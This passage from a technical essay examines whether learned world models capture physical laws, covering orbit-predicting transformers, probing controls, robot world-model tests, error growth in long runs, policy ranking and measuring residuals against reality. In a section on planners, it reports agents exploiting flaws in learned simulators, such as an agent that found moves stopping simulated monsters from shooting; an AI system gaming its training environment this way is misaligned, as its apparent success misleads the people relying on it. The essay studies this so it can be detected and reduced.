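where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force vector at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, trained it on these, and had it predict the others. The predictions were poor. An oracle that knew the true state and averaged the two most similar labelled points did well with the same data, so the examples were sufficient for a learner that used the right variables.

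A larger test used only the strength of the force. The researchers trained the network on 9,000 two-body systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They also gave it the force at two moments in each test system, so that within a system only the effect of distance remained to be worked out. They then ran symbolic regression on the network's answers, a search through many possible formulas for one that fits. They did this for five random samples of the test data, which they call galaxies:

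| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same search, applied to the oracle's answers, found Newton's law in all five samples.

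Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That is a fair description of its answers, but the network need not contain five laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the answers follow no simple rule, small differences between samples can change which formula wins. The failure to find Newton's law is the solid part of the result. (Three language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly when given ten force values per system, though the prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces.)

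### How the same kind of network learned ellipses or forces

In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford traced the failure to three design choices and changed each of them.

A transformer begins training with an unrelated random vector for each token. When the tokens are position bins, two neighbouring bins start out no more alike than two at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear readout of a bin's position had an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distance this badly will have difficulty learning a law that depends on it.

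Liu and colleagues studied the problem with simple waves in one dimension. For a vocabulary of V bins and D training tokens, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

With twice as many bins, the network therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. The simpler remedy was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins.

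Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. In their reply, Liu and colleagues explain that when a network predicts a whole orbit, each prediction becomes an input to the next, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this because every prediction has to land on one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every training set size they tried.

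These two changes gave accurate orbits, but the network still didn't represent forces well. The third change was to limit its context, the number of past positions it could use. With a context of 100, linear readouts recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. With a context of two, they recovered the force almost perfectly:

| Context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
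| 100 positions | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The reason lies in the form of Newton's law. It gives a planet's acceleration, and over a short time step Δt two positions are enough to turn an acceleration into the next position:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the sun. For a circular orbit of radius 1 with Δt = 0.2, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, continuing in a straight line misses the true next position by 0.04. Adding the acceleration term reduces the error to about 0.0001. A network with a context of two can therefore predict well by computing something very close to the force.

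A network that sees fewer than three positions can't easily use the geometric method, because it takes three to determine an ellipse with the sun at one focus. With 100 positions, a network can fit the ellipse and follow it, and small errors in the positions tend to average out. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing between the two networks by prediction error would have meant picking the one without a good representation of the force.

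### Whether to blame the architecture or the training

The reply rules out the simplest explanation, that transformers can't represent such a law. It also makes a shortage of data an unlikely explanation, because in the one-dimensional tests with 7,000 bins, the gains slowed markedly as the training data approached 100 million tokens. The outcome depended on how the researchers presented positions to the network, what noise they added and how much past context the network received. Even when those choices were right, the training task didn't require the network to compute forces, and using ellipses was a better way to do the task.

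The Manhattan navigation models that Vafa and other colleagues trained on taxi routes in 2024 show the same thing with different data. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, compared models trained on shortest routes with models trained on random walks. They could reliably read off the current intersection for 12.7% of intersections in a shortest-route model and 99.6% in a random-walk model. Random walks expose the model to far more of what can happen at each intersection. The training objective also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training a transformer to predict its own next internal state, as well as the next turn, gave a more consistent street map.

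However, Liu and colleagues' result covers only part of Newton's law of gravitation. The sun's pull at any given distance was the same in all of their simulations, so the network could learn how force changes with distance but not how it depends on mass. They also chose a context of two because they already knew the form of the law, which someone looking for an unknown law would not know. *From Kepler to Newton* says in its abstract that the law is "impossible to learn" without such built-in assumptions, but a handful of experiments can't show that.

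The two teams also tested different things. Vafa and colleagues trained their network on forces to see whether it would use Newton's variables when it learned a new task. Liu and colleagues tested whether they could read the force from their network's internal state. They did not repeat the first test, which their two-step network might fail.

### Reading and changing the internal state

Liu and colleagues used a linear probe. In this method, a researcher records a network's internal numbers for many inputs, fits a weighted sum of them to a known quantity such as the force, and checks the fit on new inputs. A good fit shows that the quantity is easy to read from those numbers, but not that training put it there or that the network uses it.

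A readout can mislead because it can recover a physical quantity even from an untrained network. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained the world model DreamerV3 on video of a frictionless pendulum, then searched its internal state for a quantity that stays constant during each swing. For such a pendulum, that quantity is the energy. In three trained networks, the quantity found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the true energy. But in six networks with random, untrained parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, and four passed the threshold of 0.7 that Bao had carried over from earlier work. An untrained network can scramble the pendulum's angle and speed without losing that information, so a flexible enough formula can still compute the energy from the network's internal state.

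The reply gives no scores for untrained networks. The force in its simulations depends only on the planet's current position, which is one of the inputs, so some of the long-context network's R² of about 0.9 may come from the input and the probe. The short-context network's R² of 0.999 is harder to explain this way.

Running the same probe on an untrained network, or on one trained on shuffled data, can separate these possibilities. Shuffling keeps the same items but destroys their order. A small study from 2026 used both controls on seven kinds of sequence, including Othello games, Bach's music and routes through cities. It compared networks trained on the real data, on data shuffled within each sequence, and on data shuffled across the whole collection. On city routes, the probe's accuracy at locating the current position was 0.51 to 0.55 higher than for an untrained network when the data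 were real, but only 0.01 higher when they were fully shuffled, so the order of the places mattered. However, most of the position information that affected the output was already in the fixed vectors for individual places, so it reflected which places tend to occur together more than any tracking of the route.

The author also published predictions for two of the seven domains before training the networks. These assumed that a network keeps a feature only if it needs the feature to predict the next item. A network that finds its way through a maze needs its current square and its goal, but not its starting square. The author therefore predicted that a probe for the starting square would beat the untrained network by no more than 0.10, but the margin was 0.15. In records of web traffic, a probe for a running count that the network should not have needed beat the untrained network by 0.22,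 even after the author corrected for position in the sequence. Both predictions failed, which suggests that networks can hold information that has no obvious use in their task. These networks were tiny, but the result is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that a network uses the information.

To test whether a model uses part of its internal state, researchers change that part and see how the output changes. In a transplant, they replace it with the corresponding part from another situation. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar with the random-walk taxi model. They subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the vector for another one, from which a different turn would reach the destination. In a test on 200 scenes, the model chose that turn 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the change and 8% when they used vectors for random intersections.

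Bao's version of this test corrected the pendulum model as it ran. The energy-like quantity drifted when the model predicted many frames without seeing new ones. Pushing the quantity back towards its starting value reduced the error by about 3% in all three networks, while constraints chosen at random typically raised the error by more than 50%. In one network, though, 3 of the 20 random constraints reduced the error more than the correction did.

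The layers where physical information is easiest to read are not always the ones that most affect a model's output. In a video model studied in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), disturbing other layers changed the video more.

The taxi model also shows that bad output is weak evidence that a model lacks an accurate map. In 2024, the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it looked nothing like Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues nevertheless found an accurate map inside the same model. The vectors for thousands of intersections share a small space, and on long journeys the signal for the current intersection could weaken until the signal for a wrong one became stronger. On test journeys much longer than those in training, 8.5% contained an impossible turn. Strengthening the correct signal reduced this to 2.7%. The earlier conclusion that the taxi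 models had only a patchwork of guesses still fits those trained on shortest routes. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) makes a similar point about video models, which may produce a wrong video because they have the wrong state, even if they have learned the law.

### What a pass and a failure mean

| Tool | If the model passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The quantity is easy to read from the internal state, perhaps also in an untrained network | The quantity may be absent, or present in a nonlinear form or in another layer |
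| Probe with untrained and shuffled controls | Training on data with the right order made the quantity easier to read; the network may not use it | The inputs, or simple counts of what occurs, may explain the probe's score |
| Transplant | The network uses this part of its state for the output tested | The network may not use it, or the researcher changed the wrong layer or changed it by the wrong amount |
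| Inductive-bias probe | The network generalizes from a few examples as the law's variables would suggest | The network does not rely on those variables for new tasks, though it may contain them |

The failures in the third row can result purely from how the test was set up. In the taxi model, changing only the strength of the edit moved the success rate between 49% and 93%. Scores from inductive-bias probes similarly depend partly on how long the extra training lasts. For one Othello network, the score for respecting state fell from 0.76 after 10 steps to 0.55 after 500. A tester should therefore try several settings and include an oracle to show that the new task is possible with the examples given.

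All four tools require the tester to name the law or the variables in advance. A model that fails every test for Newton's force may have learned ellipses instead, but only a test for ellipses would reveal that.

### When a patchwork of rules is enough

Someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month may reasonably ask why the force matters. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, an essay on the reply, Liu points out that people can judge the path of a ball without solving Newton's equations. Liu argues that when a model has only one task, several different world models may do it equally well.

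This is right for forecasts under familiar conditions. The network that fitted ellipses was more accurate than the one that computed forces, and NASA's tool for the space station's solar arrays worked with a crude representation of the station. If people use a model only under conditions in which it has been checked, they lose nothing if it hasn't learned the physical law.

A network can predict orbits almost perfectly and still be useless to an engineer who has a different question, such as how strongly gravity pulls on a spacecraft. Among the five model designs that Vafa and colleagues tested on Othello, those with better inductive-bias scores also tended to do better on new questions about the board. The correlation ranged from about 0.5 to 0.97, depending on the question, but five designs are too few to measure it well.

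It is weaker still when the conditions change. Put a second star of similar mass near the first, and the planet's path is generally no longer an ellipse. Newton's law still applies, because one can add the pulls of the two stars. Liu concedes that the geometric method fails for chaotic motion, which is common when three bodies attract one another. The taxi models show how sudden such a failure can be. When Beckmann and colleagues repeatedly forced them off their preferred route, a random-walk model still reached its destination 63% of the time. A model trained on shortest routes almost never did. (Whether a model can predict the results of actions is a wider question, which needs tests of its own.)

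A single approximate rule is safer than a patchwork of rules because we can say in advance where it should hold. Kepler's ellipses, for example, should hold when a light body orbits a heavy one and nothing else pulls hard on either. Users of a patchwork have to test it to find where one rule gives way to another, and they may not notice when they have crossed such a boundary. A law can also make an error informative. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where calculations put it, so astronomers used Newton's law to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the difference. They found Neptune close to that position. With a set of rules fitted to the old orbit of Uranus, they could have refitted the rules to the new observations, but they would not have known where to look for Neptune.

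## Test predictions about actions and long runs

A planner that tries out a robot's actions in a world model needs correct predictions for actions the robot has not yet taken, often dozens of steps ahead. Developers usually train the model on the easier task of predicting the next camera image from earlier images and the action the robot actually took.

A model can do that task well and still be useless for planning. Suppose a cup covers 20 × 20 pixels of a 256 × 256 image. That is only 0.6% of the image, so a model that keeps the cup upright when the real one starts to tip still gets almost every pixel right. Or suppose that 95 of 100 recorded pushes moved the cup to the right. A model that ignores the action and always predicts a move to the right is correct for 95% of the recorded pushes, but wrong whenever the planner considers a push to the left.

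An intervention test exposes this second fault. The tester starts twice from the same state, pushes the cup left once and right once, and compares the difference between the two predictions with the difference between the two real results. If each push moves the cup 5 cm, the real results are 10 cm apart, but a model that ignores the action predicts the same result for both pushes.

Giving a model the actions does not guarantee that it uses them. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of feeding a robot's actions into the same video model, scoring how closely the arm in the generated video followed the path of the real arm. Without any actions, the score was 0.158. It was only slightly better, at 0.162, when the network received the actions as a separate list through cross-attention. It rose to 0.353 when the network received the intended movement drawn as a map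 lined up with the image.

### Scenes that look alike

A tester can also keep the action fixed and change physical properties that the camera cannot capture. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) does this with scenes built in physics simulators. In several scenes, a ball rolls down a ramp and hits a tower of wood or steel blocks, one or two walls of jelly, or a cup of water. In others, a robot arm pushes a wall at different heights or pours liquids of different viscosity. As with the sliding block, the picture is not enough to predict what will happen.

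They tested three kinds of model:

| Model | Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images | Predict the outcome from a still picture and a description | It named relevant effects but often not the outcome |
| LTX-2, a video generator | Continue the scene from its first frame and a text prompt | Objects moved wrongly after contact, and water behaved inconsistently |
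| V-JEPA 2-AC, a joint-embedding model that takes actions as input | Choose an arm movement that pushes the wall as intended | The movement only partly produced the intended result and did not adapt reliably when the wall was concrete |

With little context, GPT-5.5 sometimes predicted that the ball would miss its target or never start rolling. Most of these mistakes disappeared when the researchers stated that an aluminium ball rolls down the ramp and hits the target. But GPT-5.5 still tended to predict that a single jelly wall would bend or slide. In the simulator, the wall toppled forward because the ball struck it below its centre of mass. When asked how a change would affect the outcome, GPT-5.5 usually got the direction right, recognizing for example that honey sloshes less than water, but it often left open whether the cup would tip.

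Thorpe and colleagues count this hesitation as a failure, but some of it was reasonable. The two jelly walls stayed upright and slid because the table had low friction, which neither the picture nor the prompt showed. Given only the picture and prompt, a good forecaster would give more than one outcome and explain what each depends on. LTX-2's errors are harder to excuse, because inconsistent water is wrong whatever the materials are.

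V-JEPA 2-AC failed for a different reason. Its planner picks the actions whose predicted embedding is closest to the embedding of a picture of the goal. That distance doesn't reflect the force needed to reach the goal, so a movement that would work on a light wall can score just as well on a concrete one.

These tests show that such failures occur, but not how often. Thorpe and colleagues describe their results without giving error rates, and they tested against a simulator, not a real ramp or robot.

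### The simplest model that answers the question

Their remedy is to start from a question about an action and build the simplest physical description that can answer it. Suppose a robot has to pour half a glass of an unknown liquid into a jar:

1. List what the answer depends on: the shape of the containers, the amount of liquid, the tilt of the glass and the viscosity. The colour of the jar can be left out.
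2. Make a test pour with a fixed movement. Record how fast the jar fills, when the first liquid arrives, how much stays in the glass and how much spills.
3. Simulate the same pour with many different viscosities and keep the values that match the record.
4. Use those values to search for a tilt and a duration that transfer half a glass without spilling.
5. If the remaining values would require different movements, watch the level in the jar and stop when it is high enough.

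The test pour is an intervention that reveals a hidden property. In the simulations, the robot had to tilt the glass longer to pour honey than water. A model of what pouring usually looks like could easily miss this difference.

Like NASA's tool for the space station, such a model can be crude and still serve its purpose. The approach is weakest at the first step, because someone has to know that viscosity matters, and a simple model that omits the decisive variable will give a precise but wrong answer. Thorpe and colleagues propose an "orchestrator", a program that would choose the variables and simulation method for each question and request more evidence when needed. They call building one the central open problem. They also accept a learned simulator in place of equations written by people, if it preserves the distinctions that affect the answer.

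### How small errors grow

In a long run, each prediction becomes the input to the next. Let sₜ be the true state after t steps and ŝₜ the model's prediction of it, with the same actions in both. One step of the real world turns a state s into F(s), and one step of the model turns it into F̂(s). Now make two assumptions:

- From any state, a single step of the model is off by at most ε.
- A single step of the real world multiplies the distance between two states by at most L.

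If eₜ is the distance between ŝₜ and sₜ, then

eₜ₊₁ = |F̂(ŝₜ) − F(sₜ)| ≤ |F̂(ŝₜ) − F(ŝₜ)| + |F(ŝₜ) − F(sₜ)| ≤ ε + Leₜ

The ε is the new error from this step, and Leₜ is the old error carried forward. If the run starts from the correct state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and after T steps

e_T ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

When L = 1, the sum is just T copies of ε. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01 and T = 50:

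| L | What the world does to a small difference | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shrinks it, as when two marbles settle at the bottom of a bowl | 0.10 |
| 1 | Preserves it | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | Enlarges it, as when two pencils fall from balancing on their points | about 11.6 |

If these numbers are metres, a model that is never off by more than a centimetre in one step could be off by half a metre after 50 steps in the second case and by more than 11 metres in the third. Halving ε halves the bound, but when L = 1.1 the bound grows back to its old size in only about seven more steps.

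This is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. But the first assumption is a strong one, because ε has to hold for every state the run could reach, while developers normally measure the average error on recorded states. Once a run drifts into states unlike the training data, its errors per step can be much larger than that average. A planner can limit the accumulated error by taking one step, getting a new camera image and planning again. This works less well when the right first step depends on what happens fifty steps later.

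Ma and colleagues saw this drift in robot videos 40 seconds long. Several general video models produced plausible clips at first, but then the viewpoint wandered and objects changed identity. Adding a memory that always kept the first frame reduced the drift considerably.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to training. A model trained only on correct past frames does not learn to cope with its own slightly wrong ones, and the planet-predicting networks had the same problem. Training on the model's own predictions helps, but it also teaches the model to follow actions less closely. If the predicted gripper is a centimetre to one side of the real one, for example, the recorded action no longer leads to the recorded result. Jeon and colleagues therefore mix slightly wrong frames with frames from the data.

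### A maze with walls of the same colour

A run can go wrong because the model has learned the rule of motion badly or because its embedding is a poor basis for any rule. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*. They used two mazes and a Minecraft landscape, all with fixed layouts, which an agent sees in first person as it moves forward or turns. The same actions from the same starting point always produce the same images, so every prediction has one right answer.

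One experiment compared two models of the same design over 63 steps. The first learned its embedding by compressing and reconstructing images. The second, called the oracle, received the agent's true position and heading. The oracle's images stayed almost perfect to the end, while the first model's error climbed quickly. A model of this design could therefore learn the rule of motion, and the embedding was the main obstacle.

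Xia and colleagues attribute the failure to how the first model arranged the images. Training on reconstruction puts pictures that look alike close together, so two pink walls at opposite ends of the maze can get nearly the same embedding. A tiny error then moves the model from one wall to the other. In 10,000-frame runs, it could spend thousands of frames in front of a wall of a single colour.

The improved version pulls together embeddings of images from the same stretch of a journey and pushes apart those from different journeys. It also combines several recent images, which helps it distinguish places that look identical. The error in reading off position and heading fell from 0.082 to 0.031 in the small maze and from 0.137 to 0.081 in Minecraft. Long runs also became more accurate, but still fell well short of the oracle.

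However, the oracle's coordinates were well arranged and also contained information that a single image lacks, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed.

### Convincing video and correct physics

A viewer can easily mistake a convincing clip for a correct prediction, so a physics benchmark for video models should score appearance and outcome separately. Thorpe and colleagues cite a 2024 study that tested video models on simple mechanics under unfamiliar conditions. The models' errors could depend more on which training scenes looked similar than on the variables that govern motion.

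*MiraBench* (2026) tests newer models on robot tasks. One part changes a scene or an instruction so that the robot ought to fail, then records how often the model shows it succeeding anyway:

| Model | Visual quality, out of 5 | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B | 3.52 | 0% |
| DreamDojo-2B | 2.20 | 60.0% |
| Happy Horse | 1.76 | 37.9% |

DreamDojo's videos looked better than Happy Horse's but showed more false successes, although the best-looking model was also the most accurate. DreamDojo is a world model made for robots, while Wan is a general video generator, so specialized training doesn't guarantee accuracy. The false-success rates are rough because each model had only about 30 clips. A model with a true rate of 10% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing no false successes in 29 clips.

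A tester should check that the model can tell good actions from bad ones, as well as measuring its rate of false successes, because a model that always predicts failure would have no false successes. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that training a model on new examples of failed attempts reduced its optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but also lowered the predicted value of actions that succeeded.

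Ma and colleagues had people grade long generated videos from 0 to 3, with two points for a correct outcome and one for realism. They compared these grades with automatic measures across the entries to a public challenge. Scores for a steady background were negatively correlated with the grades (−0.45), since a frozen video has a perfectly steady background but shows no response to any action. Scores that a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) gave for the quality of contact between objects had a correlation of −0.11 with the grades, which is a reason for caution about automatic judges of physics.

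Measures of visual fidelity had the highest correlation with the grade of any group, 0.78. This seems to conflict with the abstract of *GigaWorld-1*, which claims that following actions over long runs matters more than short-term realism. But part of the correlation is built in, because the grade gives a point for realism, so it does not show that making a video more realistic would make its outcome more accurate.

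### A planner searches for the model's mistakes

A planner picks the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, which is often one that the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true score of 50, and the model's scores are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. The winning plan will have a predicted score of about 66, though its true score is still 50. With only 10 plans, the winner's predicted score would be about 58. Comparing more plans therefore widens the gap between the winner's predicted and true scores, even if the model's average error stays the same.

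In a 2018 paper, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned world model of a game based on Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs. The agent discovered a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. In the setting with the least randomness, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the actual game, slightly fewer than an agent that acted at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random so that the agent could not rely on such flaws. At the best setting, it survived for an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. Increasing the randomness further made the results worse.

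The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a robot could be rewarded in a learned simulator for passing its hand through an object. It recommends testing a simulator by training an agent to exploit it, and warns that a simulator good enough to compare existing controllers may still be unsafe for training new ones.

Training a controller inside a world model can make it worse without inflating the model's predictions, so a developer who checks only for suspiciously high predictions can miss the damage. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, took ten controllers for each of two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure, and trained them further inside a fixed world model. Before this training, the cheetah controllers had scored from about 40 to 116 in the original simulator, and the walker controllers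 from 24 to 171. Afterward, their scores there fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, but the scores that the model predicted did not rise on average.

### Ranking robot policies

The best evidence for learned simulators comes from a more modest use, comparing finished policies. A policy is the controller that turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's actions. Testing policies on real robots is slow. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. If a learned simulator ranked policies in the same order as tests on real robots, developers could run most of their tests in the simulator.

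A simulator can be wrong about every policy and still rank them correctly. Let J(π) be the true score of policy π and b(π) the simulator's error in that score. The predicted difference between policies π and μ is

[J(π) + b(π)] − [J(μ) + b(μ)] = [J(π) − J(μ)] + [b(π) − b(μ)]

Any error that the two policies share cancels out when they are compared, just as a kitchen scale that reads 200 g too high still shows which of two bags is heavier. Ariq and Ahmad's model misordered about 2% of the pairs of cheetah controllers and about 10% of the pairs of walker controllers.

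Jeon and colleagues compared their simulator with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials with real robots in many places. They started the simulator from the first camera images of the real trials and let eight policies act in it for 30 seconds at a time. Each policy saw the simulated result of its last action before choosing the next one. A vision-language model graded the 4,186 resulting videos. The policies' scores correlated with the leaderboard at 0.989. The rank correlation was 0.970, about what swapping two neighbours in the order would produce. The comparison took 100 GPU-hours on high-end graphics processors.

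The grader gave partial credit for progress and tried not to penalize a policy when the simulator made an object vanish. With only success-or-failure grades, the rank correlation fell to 0.922.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar result for six policies from RoboArena, each tested in 90 sessions. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983. But this test was easier than Jeon and colleagues', because the simulator received the actions that each policy had chosen in the real session, so errors in the simulated images could not change a policy's actions.

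Smaller studies also find that scores in learned simulators agree with scores on real robots, though the simulators tend to make tasks look too easy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of policies from 20 starting arrangements per task, in a learned simulator and on real robots. The two sets of scores had a strong positive correlation, but scores were slightly higher in the simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares only three policies on three tasks, with five real trials of each policy on each task. Both of its world models overestimated the policies' progress. A random ranking of three policies has a 1 in 6 chance of being correct, so agreement in this study is weak evidence.

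These results are much stronger evidence than a good score for image quality, because the simulators' rankings could have disagreed with those of the real robots. They do not show that every learned simulator can rank policies reliably. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six world models that ranked the same five policies. As in many such studies, these correlations were measured against a conventional robot simulator, so even the highest does not establish how the policies would rank on real robots.

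### Close contests and new conditions

A high correlation is easier to get when the policies differ greatly in ability. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two learned simulators on eight policies whose success rates in a conventional simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. PrimeSim put all eight in the right order. The other, a general video model adapted to the task, had a respectable correlation of 0.91, but it went wrong among the three best policies:

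| Success rate in the conventional simulator | Underestimate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 12.0 points | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 12.7 points | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 18.3 points | 66.7% |

It ranked the best policy below the other two. Developers usually want to choose between policies that are all fairly good, so the overall correlation can hide the errors that matter most to them.

Choosing the top-ranked policy from a long list is also a kind of search, and it favours policies that the simulator overrates. When Ariq and Ahmad increased the number of candidate policies for the walker from 8 to 32, the average gap between the chosen policy and the best one grew from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalized scale. The gap shrank for the cheetah, where the model's ranking was nearly perfect.

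*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of October 2026, adds that agreement depends on which policies the researchers tested. A simulator that ranks familiar policies well may misrank one that enters new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Jeon and colleagues tried their simulator on edited pictures of spacecraft cabins, mines and disaster sites, and the scores still correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. The simulator therefore kept roughly the same ranking when the scenery changed, but nobody ran real robots in those places, where they might rank differently.

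Predicting how often a policy fails is easier than predicting why. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared failures in seven world models with failures in conventional simulators and on a humanoid robot. In one example, a robot picks up a cloth and drops it, but the model shows it reaching for the basket instead. Both attempts fail, but an engineer who trusted the model would try to improve the robot's choice of target instead of its grip. On one set of simulated tasks, the models' predicted rates for each type of failure were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. All seven models, including the one that tracked success rates best, were poor at predicting which policies fail at which stage.

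Zhang and colleagues also moved, turned or resized objects until a previously successful policy began to fail. In 95.2% of these comparisons on the same tasks, the models predicted too small a change in the success rate. A developer who relied on them could overestimate how far a basket can move before the robot can no longer use it.

Better training can reduce some of these errors. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that an ordinary world model often showed the task as completed after a failed grasp, and that a corrected version reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a simulator.

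A developer can also combine a learned simulator with a few real trials. Ariq and Ahmad used their world model to decide which policies to compare first, but eliminated a policy only when new trials showed that it was worse. They ran these trials in the original simulator, which stood in for reality. With 16 or 32 trials, the combined method found better policies for the walker than a method that used trials alone. With 64, the trials-only method did better. The combined method could seldom prove that it had found the best policy. Even with 64 trials, it reached a definite verdict in only 13% of cases for the cheetah and in none for the walker.

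## Measure the residual between prediction and reality

In many tests of learned simulators, a conventional simulator stands in for the world. To find out how far a model is from the world itself, someone has to measure the world and compare. The reality residual is a measurement minus the model's prediction of it, in the units of the measurement:

r = y − ŷ

The residual is y − ŷ, where y is the measurement and ŷ is the prediction. If a model predicts that a pan of water will reach 80 °C after five minutes and a thermometer reads 74 °C, the residual is −6 °C. Several professions already compute this "reality residual" under other names. Control engineers call it an innovation, and weather forecasters call it a departure. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) subtracts the measurement from the prediction instead and calls the result a comparison error.

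### Why the residual needs physical units

Developers often train a world model to predict its own next embedding and report the error. Suppose the encoder turns every image into the vector (0, 0, 0), and the predictor always returns (0, 0, 0). The error in latent space is zero for a falling cup, a blizzard and a blank wall, yet the model contains no information about any of them.

Methods such as LeJEPA prevent this total collapse, but a latent error is still hard to interpret. Halving every number in the embedding and adjusting the predictor to match halves the error without improving the model. An encoder can also drop the one quantity that matters, and errors in that quantity then can't show up in latent space.

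A tester therefore has to turn the prediction into a quantity an instrument can measure, such as a position in metres. If the model predicts images, the tester can run the same tracking program on the predicted and real images, and convert pixels to centimetres using a ruler in the shot. If the model predicts only embeddings, the tester can use separate data to fit a readout from the embedding to the measured quantity. The readout's own errors count towards the prediction's uncertainty.

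### Predict, measure, subtract, divide

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the prediction before taking the measurement, along with the inputs and the expected uncertainty.
2. Take the measurement and subtract the prediction.
3. Divide the residual by the expected uncertainty.
4. Repeat under different conditions and at different times, and look for patterns.

Consider the sliding block again. An engineer assumes that it weighs 1 kg and predicts that it will slide 1.02 m after a push of 2 N·s. It stops after 0.26 m. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02 m, so

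r = 0.26 − 1.02 = −0.76 m

r / σ = −0.76 / 0.02 = −38

If measurement errors follow a bell curve, they exceed two standard deviations about one time in twenty, and five standard deviations less than once in a million. An error of 38 standard deviations is too large to be chance. Something in the prediction or the measurement is wrong, though we can't tell from the error's size alone whether it is the mass, the friction, the push or a misread tape measure.

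More pushes can reveal a pattern:

| Push | Predicted | Measured | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N·s | 0.26 m | 0.06 m | −0.20 m |
| 2 N·s | 1.02 m | 0.26 m | −0.76 m |
| 3 N·s | 2.30 m | 0.57 m | −1.73 m |

The block always goes about a quarter as far as predicted, so the residual grows with the predicted distance. If the engineer had started the tape at the wrong mark, the residual would have been the same each time. A residual that drifts from zero to −0.05 m over a month might mean that the table is getting rougher. The average residual can hide these patterns, because errors of +0.3 m at one end of the table and −0.3 m at the other average to zero.

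### The innovation test

Engineers who track moving objects, such as aircraft, repeat this comparison many times a second. They usually use the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It alternates between predicting the object's state and correcting the prediction with a measurement. The measurement minus the prediction is called the innovation.

Suppose a camera follows the block as it slides. From the last position and speed, the filter predicts that the block is now at 0.40 m, with a standard deviation of 0.03 m. The camera reads 0.45 m, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.02 m. The innovation is 0.05 m. Its expected variance is the sum of the two variances, 0.03² + 0.02² = 0.0013 m², and the test statistic is

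d² = 0.05² / 0.0013 = 1.92

If the model and the noise estimates are right and the errors follow a bell curve, d² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 1.92 is unremarkable. The filter now moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the camera's reading. That fraction is the prediction's share of the total variance, 0.0009/0.0013 = 0.69, which gives a new position of about 0.435 m.

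With several sensors, the same test uses matrices:

ν = y − Hx̂

S = HPHᵀ + R

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

The vector x̂ is the predicted state and P is the covariance matrix of its errors. H converts a state into the readings it should produce, R is the covariance of the sensor noise, and S is the expected covariance of the innovation ν. With m independent readings at a time, d² has m degrees of freedom.

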